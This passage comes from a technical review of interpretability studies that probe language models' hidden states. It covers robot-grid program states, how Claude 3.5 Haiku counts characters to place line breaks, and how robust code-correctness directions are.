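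Even if the hidden states contained only the starting grid and a list of commands, a large probe could learn to run the program and work out the resulting states itself. To test this, the researchers gave the commands new meanings, ran the same programs again and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original hidden states. A probe that computes the states itself should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

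In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. The linear probe's score for the state after the next command fell from 63.2% to 57.3%, while the largest probe's score fell only from 82.3% to 80.6%. In a second version, all five commands got different meanings, and the linear probe's score fell to 53.1% and the largest probe's to 76.1%. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the original meanings, and that the probes did not compute the states entirely on their own.

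But the second version isn't a fair comparison. Two of the five commands turn the robot under the original meanings and four do under the new ones, so the robot's direction is harder to track. In a related test without the target grids, most of the linear probe's loss was in direction. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but produced much smaller differences. These nearly disappeared when Jin and Rinard removed the target grids and tested for the state one command back. The probe with one hidden layer then scored 79.8% for the original meanings and 79.5% for the swapped ones. They note that swapping left and right is a demanding test, because a probe can often get the swapped path by mirroring the original.

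The experiment changes what the probe has to predict but not the model, so it can't show whether the model uses these states. Probe scores rose with the share of correct programs in the second half of training. This would happen if the model used the states, but both could also improve for other reasons. One could test whether the model uses the states by changing the robot's direction in the hidden state and checking whether the model writes different turns.

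There is better evidence that the model didn't simply memorise the states. All training programs had at least six commands, so the training data included no grids produced by fewer. The largest probe still read the robot's position correctly in 93% of cases after one command and 75% after five. No test program had more than ten commands.

These programs and those in the variable experiment contain no loops, conditions or nested expressions. The models therefore did not need to build a syntax tree, the kind of structure that Rofin and colleagues propose to explain the delayed features in Gemma 2. The experiments with artificial grammars come closer to that explanation, although those grammars are not programming languages.

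### Counting characters to end a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a procedure in a commercial model trained on ordinary text. Anthropic first published the work in October 2025. Many documents limit the length of each line, so a model has to predict where the line breaks go. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum." The eight remaining characters are too few for the word and the space before it, so the model should break the line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

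Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line of a text. It sees only tokens, so it has to add up their lengths, infer the limit from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the next word. Gurnee and colleagues traced these steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line has so far.
2. At each line break, the model represents the width of the line that has just ended.
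3. Later heads compare the current count with that width to estimate the space left.
4. Near the end of the model, this estimate and the length of the likely next word lie along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The model represents each count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, which makes the comparison in the third step possible. If each count were a distance along one direction, a head comparing a query with a key would multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the limit. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of points so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width of 50. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the limit is close. A single head might respond the same way to 5 and 17 remaining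 characters, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances.

To test whether the model uses these estimates, the team removed the directions for the character count. This greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing either the character count or the estimate of the remaining space with a different value changed whether the model broke the line.

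The two stored numbers differ in how soon they are useful. The current count can affect the next prediction, so a model could learn it directly. The width of the previous line matters little for the first word of the new line but becomes important near the new line's end, so it is a candidate for pre-caching. But the model counts characters at every token, so the same weights may produce the width at the line break anyway. The model does have separate features for line widths, which may mean that it learned something specific to line breaks, but the study did not track how those features formed during training.

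The procedure is only approximate, unlike a program that counts characters exactly. Probes that read the current count had a typical error of about five characters, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute some of this to noise in the model's representation. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count by diverting the attention heads involved.

### How stable is a reading of code correctness?

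Researchers have also tried to read from a model's hidden states whether a finished program is correct. The model could work this out by running the program internally, but it might also recognise signs of poor code without running anything. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested how much these readings depend on the method used to obtain them in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

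The researchers compared hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task and used the differences to find a direction for correctness. They then scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay along that direction. The test was to pick the one correct solution out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tried 576 combinations of model, dataset and method, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

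No combination of methods was best on every benchmark. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, the best approach averaged the hidden states over the whole program and took the difference between the averages for correct and incorrect solutions. It picked the right solution in 71% to 77% of cases. On HumanEval, which has simpler programming tasks, reading the last token generally worked better. When the team used the best BigCodeBench approach but computed the difference from simple tasks written by a language model, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to between 16% and 28%, about as good as guessing or worse.

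A direction could fail to transfer because the correct and incorrect solutions also differ in style. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and kept those that made the program fail its tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction based on these pairs very accurately distinguished the correct programs from the broken ones in new pairs of the same kind. But it didn't help choose among the benchmark's own candidate solutions, so it may have picked up signs of an artificial edit rather than correctness in general.

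These directions describe programs that are already complete, so they are not evidence that the model computes information in advance for later use. The study also measures how well the directions rank programs, but does not test whether the model uses them. Its results are a reason for caution about other probe studies, including Jin and Rinard's, that rely on one way of reading hidden states and one dataset.

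### A procedure or a collection of heuristics?

Some researchers think that models that appear to follow formal procedures are actually combining many rules of thumb. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that reached this conclusion about an Othello model. The variable experiment is good evidence for part of this view, because the finished model still answers with the first number whenever that works. The parity-first models also start with a property that rules out half of the answers, then seem to use a less reliable method for the rest.

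The variable model and Claude 3.5 Haiku each seem to have learned a general procedure, though the variable model combines it with a shortcut and Haiku carries it out imprecisely. When the first number is not the answer, the variable model passes the value along the links of the chain, and changing the value at one of those links usually changes the answer. A collection of shortcuts doesn't easily explain this. In Haiku, the same heads detect the approaching end of a line at many different widths, which the model could hardly do with a separate rule for each width.

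Failure on longer inputs is harder to interpret. A model that doubles the length of its segments in each layer needs seven layers for 100 rearrangements. The Pythia model in the permutation experiment has 12 layers, enough in principle for 4,096 rearrangements, so a lack of layers probably doesn't explain why accuracy fell soon after inputs exceeded the training length. The model may have learned a procedure that depends on the lengths it saw, or it may have learned a general one but be unable to find the right tokens at unfamiliar positions.

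Testing models on unusual inputs of a familiar length would better distinguish these explanations. A parity-first model might fail on a sequence of 100 rearrangements in which 90 are odd, just as Liu and colleagues' models failed on unusual numbers of ones. A model that combines segments should have no special difficulty with it, because each step still combines two rearrangements into one.
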